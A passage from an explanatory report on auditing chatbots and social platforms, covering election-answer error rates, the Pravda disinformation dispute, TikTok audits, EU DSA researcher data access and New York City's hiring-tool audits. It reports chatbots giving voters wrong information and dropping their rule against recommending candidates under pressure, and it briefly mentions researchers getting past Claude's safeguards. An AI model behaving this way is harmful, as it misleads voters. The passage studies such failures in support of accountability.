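where m is the number of answers per question, here about 90, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 to 1. Suppose ρ is 0.1. The divisor is then about 9.9, so the study is worth about 270 independent answers. The margin of error on the 45% rises from 2 percentage points to 6 for anyone who wants to generalise to other news questions. The questions did vary a great deal: leaving sources aside, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

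The BBC had run a similar test earlier, and between the two rounds the share of answers that BBC journalists graded as having significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Some of that improvement may come from easier questions. The second round's questions had to be set further in advance, so they probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

In 2025, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

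### Voting answers before the 2026 midterms

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US non-profit, commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the November 2026 midterm elections. Dewey Digital, the firm that ran it, copied its prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type. IFPG's founder reported the results in October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The test found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

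On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The project had collected 151,872 answers by then, but these rates come from a smaller October sample, and Gardner's announcement doesn't give its size. The margin of error on Claude's rate would be 13 percentage points if the sample included 50 of its answers, and 4 points if it included 500.

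McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the developer interface against those on the web and found them comparable.

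Auditors like developer interfaces because a script can send thousands of prompts through them. But the consumer product may add the company's instructions, filters and search tools to the same model. IFPG's comparison is the right kind of check, but it was internal, so outsiders can't tell whether "comparable" means the same error rate or only similar-looking answers. Publishing both sets of answers to the same questions would let them check.

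Meta had already raised this objection in 2024, when the news organisation Proof News tested chatbots on voters' questions through developer interfaces. Meta's Llama 2 model had invented a service for voting by text message. The company replied that the model was for developers and that the public would not use it for such questions, the Las Vegas Sun reported.

A second test, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), reached a similar result for Claude. The researchers tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They asked each model 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions about voting. In English, GPT-5.5 answered 89% of these accurately and completely, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for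 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This can't settle Anthropic's objection, because ISD also reached Claude through a developer interface. It also can't rank the best models. Each percentage rests on 150 answers, so the 5-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini has a margin of error of about 8 points. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude is much too large to be sampling error. ISD picked states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, where errors are more likely, so its error rates are probably higher than a national sample would give.

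In both studies, questions in Spanish got worse responses than questions in English. ISD found that 55% of Spanish answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. In IFPG's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

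The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Few people read the sites, so some researchers suspected that their real purpose was to feed false claims to AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of 450 answers. It had presented 15 of the claims to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it.

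Later that year Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated disinformation. The chatbots referred to Pravda websites in 8% of answers, and most of those answers warned that the claims were disputed or unverified.

The choice of prompts could produce a difference of this size even if both teams had tested the same chatbot. Suppose it repeats a false claim in 5% of its answers to neutral questions, 25% to leading questions and 70% to requests for propaganda. These rates are invented, but an auditor who used all three kinds equally would report

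(5% + 25% + 70%) ÷ 3 ≈ 33%

and one who used only neutral questions would report 5%. Neither would have made a mistake. The higher figure includes chatbots' willingness to help a propagandist, which is worth knowing, but it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary person asking about the war in Ukraine will be told.

The two teams also tested different chatbots at different times and chose their claims differently. NewsGuard used only claims that the Pravda network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues mixed very specific claims, such as alleged NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns, with widely discussed ones, such as alleged US biological weapons laboratories. They found that references to Pravda sites clustered around topics that mainstream news had barely covered, and concluded that the chatbots were filling these gaps, known as "data voids", with whatever sources were available.

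Later evidence fits that explanation. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. But data voids and deliberate grooming can coexist, since a propagandist would do best to publish on topics nobody else covers. An audit of answers can show that a model repeated a claim, but not why somebody put the claim online.

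NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, before debunks have reached the chatbots, and that it has given researchers "fresher" claims and prompts on request. Researchers can use fresh prompts to look for the same weakness, but not to reproduce the original figure. NewsGuard sells AI companies data on false claims and unreliable websites, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need such data. That interest is a reason to examine its prompts and grading, but it is not in itself evidence that the results are wrong.

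Companies often object in the same way when prompts put pressure on a chatbot. NPR's reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all five declined. When the reporters said they were "in a hurry" and kept asking, four produced lists of candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI called the experiment unrepresentative because it set out to get a particular response, and that Anthropic said only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one September week asked for voting advice. Both replies concern how common the behaviour is, whereas the reporters had tested whether the rule against recommending candidates held.

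### Who decides what is false

Auditors have tried several kinds of judge. ISD's staff compiled the correct answers from official election websites before grading anything. The EBU relied on journalists. In the 2024 test, each answer went to a group of experts, and an answer counted as inaccurate if most of them said so, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*

Auditors can check an answer about a registration deadline against official sources, because there is one correct answer on a given day. Official sources can't settle "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", an EBU question on which 40% of answers had significant problems other than sourcing. Proof News counted an answer from Claude as misleading because it called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue" and did not mention that official reviews had upheld the result. The answer contained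 no false statement, so its grade depended on what the experts thought a voter needed to know.

The grading rules can therefore change the headline without any change in the answers. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions in 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed. But an answer could fail on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Other audits show the same spread:

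| Audit | Stricter definition of failure | Broader definition of failure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU | Significant error of fact or quotation: 20% | Any significant problem: 45% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Inaccurate: 6% | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete: 29% |
| Gardner, voting questions | Could mislead a voter: 5.9% | Wrong or outdated: 13.9% |
| Forum AI, election questions | Factual error: nearly 36% | Fails on accuracy, bias or sources: 90% |

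The measured error rate also depends on whether the auditor counts answers or claims. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about 11% of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. States United's *AI and Elections* describes another study, for The New York Times, in which 37% to 56% of AI Overview answers lacked support. These figures may be closer than they look. If each answer makes five claims, and each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the rest, about 44% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89⁵).

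Using several graders helps only if they agree more than they would by luck. Suppose two graders each mark a random 10% of answers as false. They will agree on 82% of answers (0.9² + 0.1²) without having read any of them. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

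Auditors now often use a language model to grade answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. ISD did this for its 600 answers to leading questions that contained false or misleading claims. Its analysts checked a 5% sample, about 30 answers, and rated the grader 92% to 100% accurate. No model endorsed the false claim in more than 4% of its English answers, or two out of 50. A grader that got even one answer in 20 wrong could double that count or reduce it to zero. The finding that models usually refuted false claims is more reliable, because a few grading errors wouldn't overturn it.

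The choice of which claims to test influences an audit's result. IFPG tested chatbots only on political attacks against Democratic candidates, so its results can't show whether the chatbots treat attacks on Republicans the same way.

### Simulated accounts on TikTok

Auditors can test a chatbot by asking it questions, but a social media platform builds a different feed for each user, so auditors use simulated accounts to find out what the platform promotes.

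Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, did this for 27 weeks before and just after the 2024 US election. Every week they created 21 accounts, each of which ran for a week:

1. They gave each account a location in New York, Texas or Georgia by routing its connection through that state and faking its GPS position.
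2. On the first day, 18 of the accounts watched up to 400 videos each. Half of these accounts watched pro-Democratic or anti-Republican videos, and the other half watched the reverse. The remaining three accounts skipped this step.
3. For the next six days, each account watched the videos that TikTok recommended on its "For You" page, ten at a time with an hour's pause between batches, so as not to look like a bot.
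4. Three language models read the transcripts of the recommended videos and voted on whether each was political and which party it favoured.

The researchers then matched Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week and compared the same number of recommendations from each. They scored an account's feed as the Republican-leaning share of its political videos minus the Democratic-leaning share. If 60 of its 100 political videos leaned Republican and 25 leaned Democratic, the score would be 0.35.

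Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the other side. The pattern appeared in all three states. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues). PsyPost reports that the 11.8% figure is 11.5% in that version. Ibrahim told PsyPost that the skew came mainly from anti-Democratic videos that TikTok showed to Democratic accounts.

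To test whether Republican videos were simply more popular, the researchers calculated what the feeds would have looked like if TikTok had chosen videos by likes, views, comments, shares or followers. None of these could explain the gap. TikTok may also use signals that outsiders can't see, but such a signal could explain the result only if it differed between the parties' videos 98 times as much as likes did.

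This is good evidence that TikTok's system treated the two kinds of account differently, but weak evidence about why, and it doesn't show that anybody at TikTok intended the difference. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites the same team's earlier finding that YouTube's recommendations leaned left, so the method doesn't always find a Republican skew.

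The study also has several limits as a measure of disinformation:

- Its main result concerns partisanship, and a partisan video can be entirely true.
- Only 22.8% of the 176,252 different videos had transcripts. The researchers compared these with a sample of the rest and found no significant difference in their partisan mix.
- They ran 567 experiments but could use only 323. TikTok shut down some of the accounts, internet failures stopped others, and some watched too few videos.
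- After 11 November, TikTok's stronger bot detection ended the project, which was meant to continue until after the inauguration in January.

The accounts were also unlike most people's. A week-old account that has spent a day watching hundreds of political videos may get a very different feed from one that someone has used for years to watch cooking and football. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), another study of the same election, used about 200 simulated accounts with different interests, which helps to show how the feed responds to those interests. But scripted accounts, however many there are, can't show how many real voters saw a given video.

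### Data donation

In data donation, volunteers download their viewing history from a platform and give it to researchers, or install software that records what appears on their screens. This lets researchers see what the platform showed to people with real habits, friends and histories.

Auditors can't control the histories of volunteers who donate their records. If conservative volunteers saw more false videos than liberal ones, the platform might have favoured such videos, or the volunteers might have searched for them. Simulated accounts are better for finding the effect of the algorithm, and donated records for finding what reached people.

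Volunteers may also differ from other users. Suppose 5% of a platform's users see 40 false posts a week and the rest see one. The true average is 2.95. If the heavily exposed users are half as likely to donate their data, they make up only 2.6% of the volunteers, and the researchers measure an average of 2.0, about a third too low. Weighting the sample by age and sex won't fix this unless age and sex predict who sees false posts.

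*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes data donation as fragmented and largely retrospective. Boutopoulou led a UK taskforce report that recommends standardising donation and moving towards making it continuous. The report treats donation as a complement to scraping, which covers only public material, and to an independent body that could pass on platforms' data.

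### Finding a coordinated campaign

Suppose a thousand accounts post the same false video within an hour. One organisation may control them all, a campaign may have paid a thousand people, or a thousand fans may have copied a popular post. All three would look much the same to an outsider who can see only the posts and their timing.

The platform can see more. It may know that 900 of the accounts logged in from the same few devices, used phone numbers from one batch or bought advertising with the same card. It also keeps records of accounts it has removed, whose posts outsiders can no longer find. Releasing such data would expose innocent users too, so platforms have a legitimate reason to restrict it, though that reason is also convenient for them.

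Public behaviour can still raise a strong suspicion. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers identified thousands of bot-like accounts on TikTok that promoted Călin Georgescu, a surprise candidate in Romania's 2024 presidential election. But bot-like behaviour doesn't prove who controls an account, and rules based on it have the same problem with false flags as membership inference. If 2,000 of a million accounts belong to a campaign, a rule that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 1,600 campaign accounts and 9,980 others.

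Websites are easier to investigate from outside than accounts, because domain registrations, hosting and page code are often public. This helps auditors investigate networks such as Pravda, and it may matter more as political campaigns and influence operations write material for chatbots to repeat. Bot Mutiny reports this practice under the name "generative engine optimization". An auditor can trace a chatbot's claim to one of these sites if the chatbot cites it, but would otherwise need the chatbot's search logs or training data to find the source.

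Even a platform's records have gaps, because a careful operator can use separate devices and connections for every account, and payments to influencers may never pass through the platform. But an outside auditor usually can't test whether accounts are under common control without those records, and can get them only if the platform volunteers them or a law such as the DSA compels it to share them.

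## Legal rights to platform data and how requests have fared

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", meaning risks to society such as illegal content, discrimination, and harm to elections, public health or children. Some researchers therefore no longer have to rely on a platform's goodwill to find out which accounts share a device or whom a video reached.

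Researchers ask the platform itself for data that anyone can see on its site. To get data that outsiders can't see, they apply to a national regulator, which can order the platform to provide it. The table draws mainly on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from the European Commission's research service.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
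|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts and the number of likes on each | Which users the platform recommended a post to |
| Open since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Who can apply | Academics, non-profits and other independent researchers | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend |

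On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them, keep the data secure and ask only for what the research needs.

These conditions exclude many people who have good reason to want an audit. A novelist who suspects a company trained a model on her books doesn't qualify, because she has a commercial interest and usually no research post. A job applicant can't use Article 40 to investigate a vendor's résumé-screening tool either, because the law covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large. But a university team could ask Meta for records of which men and women saw a job advertisement, since discrimination is on the list of risks. Imana and colleagues had to infer such information from voter records and viewers' locations.

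### An application for non-public data

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their team's failed application. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study whether paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok had given some candidates an unfair advantage in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members had taken part in a pilot exercise on Article 40, so they knew the law better than most applicants.

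1. They described the risk and listed the data they wanted. Some of it was public but hard to get through TikTok's faulty research interface. The rest was non-public, such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.
2. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's online portal opened. They could send the application to the Dutch or the Irish regulator, and chose the Dutch one.
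3. The Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion. The decision belonged to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland.
4. On 19 February 2026, about 80 working days after they applied, the Irish regulator rejected the application. It had failed on five of seven points.

The team's members worked full-time at the two universities, but they failed to prove it because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The regulator also wanted more evidence that the team was independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. It found that the team had not justified the types of data and time periods it requested, or explained what it could publish without exposing personal information.

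If the regulator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and the conditions of access. TikTok could then have asked for changes, for example because some of the data didn't exist. It could also have proposed mediation, but the regulator would still have made the final decision.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own application. They had prepared it like a grant proposal, but later concluded that it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start. They had also applied before the Dutch and Irish regulators published much of their guidance. A single application, described by the applicants, can't show whether the regulator was too strict. But if every application needs that much institutional support, small research groups will find it hard to apply.

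### No approvals by mid-September 2026

Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that regulators were getting closer to granting access, although no researcher had yet obtained any.

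Regulators had still approved no applications by 16 September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. By that date, the standard 80 working days had run out for all 49 applications in the May count. Regulators can take longer if they tell the applicant why, and Weller said they ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval.

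AlgorithmWatch describes only a request for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the group already had access, writing that it was using its "vetted-researcher access" to investigate Google's AI Overviews. When a regulator approves an application, anyone will be able to see an overview of it on the EU's portal.

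Applicants also have to ask for records they have never seen. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Researchers may request data that a catalogue omits, but they have to guess that it exists. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* also tells them to check first whether public data would be enough.

### The fine against X

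There is more evidence about public data, because researchers have had a right to it since 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. About €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers. The rest was for X's misleading "blue tick" badges and its inadequate archive of advertisements.

The details became public when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives, which portrays the DSA as censorship, released a partly redacted copy of the decision. Marsh and Seiling (2026) analysed it in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X, and Seiling coordinates a project on data access, so neither is neutral. But their figures come from the Commission's decision, which drew on X's internal documents.

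For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Most of the other acceptance figures are blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether that month was typical. They also can't tell how many of the rejected applicants met the legal conditions.

How X treated applicants is therefore more informative than the percentage. X named only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It repeatedly took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks.

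X also interpreted the law narrowly. Suppose an American researcher wants to study foreign influence campaigns by collecting posts about elections in several countries, some in the EU. Marsh and Seiling explain that X would have objected because she was outside the EU, because she was studying how people misused X instead of how X worked, and because some of her data concerned countries outside the EU. The Commission rejected all three objections. Researchers can work anywhere, study content as well as algorithms, and collect data from outside the EU if it helps them understand risks inside it. They also don't need a university post to request public data.

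X steered rejected applicants towards its paid services. Successful applicants received access equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. The Commission decided that charging researchers for public data, at least without a dedicated alternative, unlawfully restricted their access.

### Scraping under the DSA

X's terms of service also banned scraping. The Commission held that a platform can't use a contract to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data. These researchers don't need permission in advance, since waiting for it could cause an "undue delay". If X detects and blocks a researcher's scraper, she has to show that she meets the conditions. She also remains responsible for protecting the personal data she collects.

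This removes some of the legal risk that led Sandvig and colleagues to favour human testers over automated ones. The American researcher in the example still faces some of that risk, because a decision under EU law does not bind a US court.

### X's appeal and action plan

X, its affiliate X.AI and Elon Musk have challenged the decision in the EU's courts. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal scholar's guide to cases under the Act, lists the challenge but no ruling on it.

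Meanwhile, X had to propose changes. The Commission accepted its action plan on 16 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers public data free of charge and stop prohibiting them from scraping. It has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes. It must then hire an outside auditor to assess them and submit the results to the Commission.

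The national regulators, who advise the Commission through the European Board for Digital Services, had objected to the plan a month earlier. They considered the changes partly adequate but judged the whole plan insufficient because its audit measures were. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. It didn't explain in its announcement what was wrong with the audit measures. If those measures are weak, X could report that it had fixed its application process without good evidence that researchers were getting data.

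Even if the plan works, it will have come late. If a researcher had asked X for data in late 2023 to study the June 2024 European elections, the vote would have been over before the Commission issued even its preliminary findings in July 2024. She would also have had no quick remedy. Researchers can complain to the Commission or a national regulator, but the Commission looks for systematic failures and does not rule on individual refusals. Marsh and Seiling say it is still unclear how a researcher should challenge a refusal.

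In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. It has since settled a different part of the Meta case, on how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation, as described in its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

### What ChatGPT's designation opens to researchers

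On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must meet the extra duties by January 2027, including risk assessments, yearly independent audits and data access for researchers. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but ChatGPT can search the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that 159.1 million people in the EU use that function.

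From January, a university team could apply for non-public records of how ChatGPT answers real questions, for example to find out how often it cites websites from the Pravda network when people ask about the war in Ukraine. Researchers can't measure this by testing the chatbot with fixed questions. The application would go through the same process that had produced no approvals by mid-September.

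The right to public data may be less useful for auditing chatbots than for auditing social media. Anyone can see posts on X, but ChatGPT normally shows a reply only to the person who asked, so its interface contains little public data to request.

It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many people use the chatbot without searching the web, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. On a narrower reading, researchers might get data about web searches but not about a conversation in which ChatGPT gives medical advice without searching.

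The designation doesn't give researchers white-box access to OpenAI's models. They can request data relevant to a systemic risk, but no approved application has yet tested whether that could include training data. The designation also applies only to ChatGPT, so a team comparing several chatbots would need black-box tests for any that the Commission has not designated.

### Researchers in Britain and the United States

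Neither Britain nor the United States has an equivalent of Article 40, although researchers in both countries can apply under it to study risks in the EU. For years many relied on free tools that platforms provided voluntarily and could withdraw at any time. Boutopoulou notes that X ended academics' free access to its data interface in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts on its platforms, the following year.

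The UK has part of the legal basis for a replacement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create a system of researcher access for online safety studies. The taskforce behind Boutopoulou's report proposes giving this job to an independent body, but its funding, governance and technical design are still undecided. The taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

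Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill on access to platform data. Until Congress passes this bill or a similar one, American researchers who study risks in the United States will usually need a company's agreement, or a court order in a lawsuit, to see non-public records.

Researchers can collect public data themselves, but most large platforms' terms of service forbid scraping. A platform can close the accounts of researchers who break the terms, or sue them for breach of contract. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform, partly over alleged scraping. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

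A researcher who wins such a case still has to pay for lawyers and may spend years in court, so the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to stop a study. Marsh and Seiling say X has been especially aggressive in suing researchers, and that Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch in 2021.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

The UK taskforce suggests a safe harbour for scraping in the public interest, which would protect people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. It wants regulators to publish clearer guidance first, and Parliament to write the protection into law later.

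Researchers who test AI models face a similar problem, because AI companies' terms commonly forbid users to get around safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues had to get around Claude's safeguards to find out how much of *Harry Potter* it would reproduce. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed that companies commit not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They also proposed that companies commit to protecting these people from having their accounts suspended, for example by giving them a fair way to appeal.

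The conditions matter because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. A company can check what the person did with the results, such as whether they reported a flaw privately or sold instructions for exploiting it. But a company that writes its own conditions can interpret them in its favour, and it can withdraw a voluntary promise. A safe harbour written into law, like the one the UK taskforce suggests, would be harder to take away.

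Under either kind, researchers would still see only what a platform displays or what a model outputs, but they would have less fear of the consequences.

### Privacy and security

Platforms have a serious privacy argument against sharing non-public records. Private messages and viewing histories can reveal a person's politics, health or sexuality, and users never agreed to take part in a study. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a quiz app to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the data went to a political consultancy.

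According to Bruns's notes, platforms argued during the debate over Article 40 that their data was too sensitive to entrust to researchers, who might handle it carelessly. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data to paying customers. Her reply is stronger for public posts, which X was selling for $5,000 a month, than for private records, which can be far more sensitive than anything in such a package.

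Most of the DSA's safeguards are for those private records. The regulator sets conditions for each approved application based on how sensitive the data is. It can require researchers to work in a secure computing environment, where they analyse the records without receiving a copy. According to Bruns, applicants must also submit a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data) and meet an international standard for information security.

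Researchers can often do without the most sensitive details. To find a coordinated campaign, they need to know that 900 accounts logged in from the same few devices, but not the owners' names or phone numbers. The platform could replace each device's identifier with a random code. Some privacy risk would remain, because someone could still identify a person by searching for the exact words of her posts. A secure environment helps prevent that by controlling what data researchers can take out.

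Platforms can also ask the regulator to amend a request that might expose trade secrets or help spammers evade detection. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that commercial concerns should not lead to automatic refusal, but can justify stricter conditions on how researchers see the data.

### Cost

Amazon went to the EU's General Court to challenge the DSA's whole regime for very large platforms, including data access. Peers reports that the court accepted that the rules impose significant costs and interfere with a company's privacy and freedom to do business, but found the interference justified, partly because the law limits which researchers can get data. Amazon has appealed.

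The cost argument has also failed in Britain, where a regulator rather than researchers demanded the data. In February 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to supply figures such as how many users had seen harmful content. X called this its most burdensome request from any regulator, and Meta said it had no clearly defined purpose (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). Ofcom replied that it needed the figures to judge whether the Online Safety Act was working, and that it had already narrowed the request.

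X said that complying would cost it millions of pounds. On 30 October the High Court in London rejected the companies' argument that Ofcom's demands were disproportionate (*Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, The Straits Times, 2026). The ruling strengthens Ofcom's power to collect data but gives outside researchers no right to see it.

The safeguards create difficulties for researchers too. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that a team with access to sensitive records probably couldn't show them to anyone else, including peer reviewers. Other scientists would have to trust the team's analysis, and the team would have to trust the platform to supply complete and accurate records. TikTok's research interface has not always done so. Scraping and data donation therefore remain useful even to a team with access to non-public data, because the team can use them to check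 the platform's records against what users saw.

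## Published reports by paid auditors

Some laws make companies hire an auditor and publish the results, so that outsiders don't have to obtain the data themselves. New York City has required this for hiring tools since 2023, and the DSA requires it for the largest platforms.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Enforcement began in July 2023.

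The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other considerations, such as a manager's opinion. An employer that interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5 on a résumé-scoring tool therefore needs an audit, but an employer that gives the same tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight doesn't.

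The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The law doesn't require tests for bias by age or disability.

The city's guidance says that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Under this law, an employer could publish a poor result, such as the impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women in one of the worked examples in the city's rules, and keep using the tool.

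An employer that uses a tool without an audit can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use is a separate violation.

### One table, and the people missing from it

Another example in the rules concerns a tool that screens résumés. These are its results by race:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
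| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45.1% | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 43.7% | 0.85 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

White applicants had the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84, which is above the four-fifths guideline. Native American applicants make up 1.6% of the total, and the rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group below 2%.

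The tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The auditor has to report that number, but not what difference those people could make. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out the possible range for real audits. They supposed first that the tool had rejected all of a group's missing members, and then that it had selected them all:

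lowest selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

highest selection rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

The next table applies this to the Black applicants in the city's example and keeps the white selection rate at 51.7%. If the 250 people had the same racial mix as the other applicants, about 38 of them would be Black.

| Assumption about the 250 people | Black applicants | Selected | Ratio to the white rate |
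|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published table | 390 | 170 | 0.84 |
| 38 are Black, and the tool rejected them all | 428 | 170 | 0.77 |
| 38 are Black, and the tool selected them all | 428 | 208 | 0.94 |
| All are Black, and the tool rejected them all | 640 | 170 | 0.51 |
| All are Black, and the tool selected them all | 640 | 420 | 1.27 |

The last two rows are very unlikely, but it would take only 22 missing Black applicants, all rejected, to bring the ratio below 0.8.

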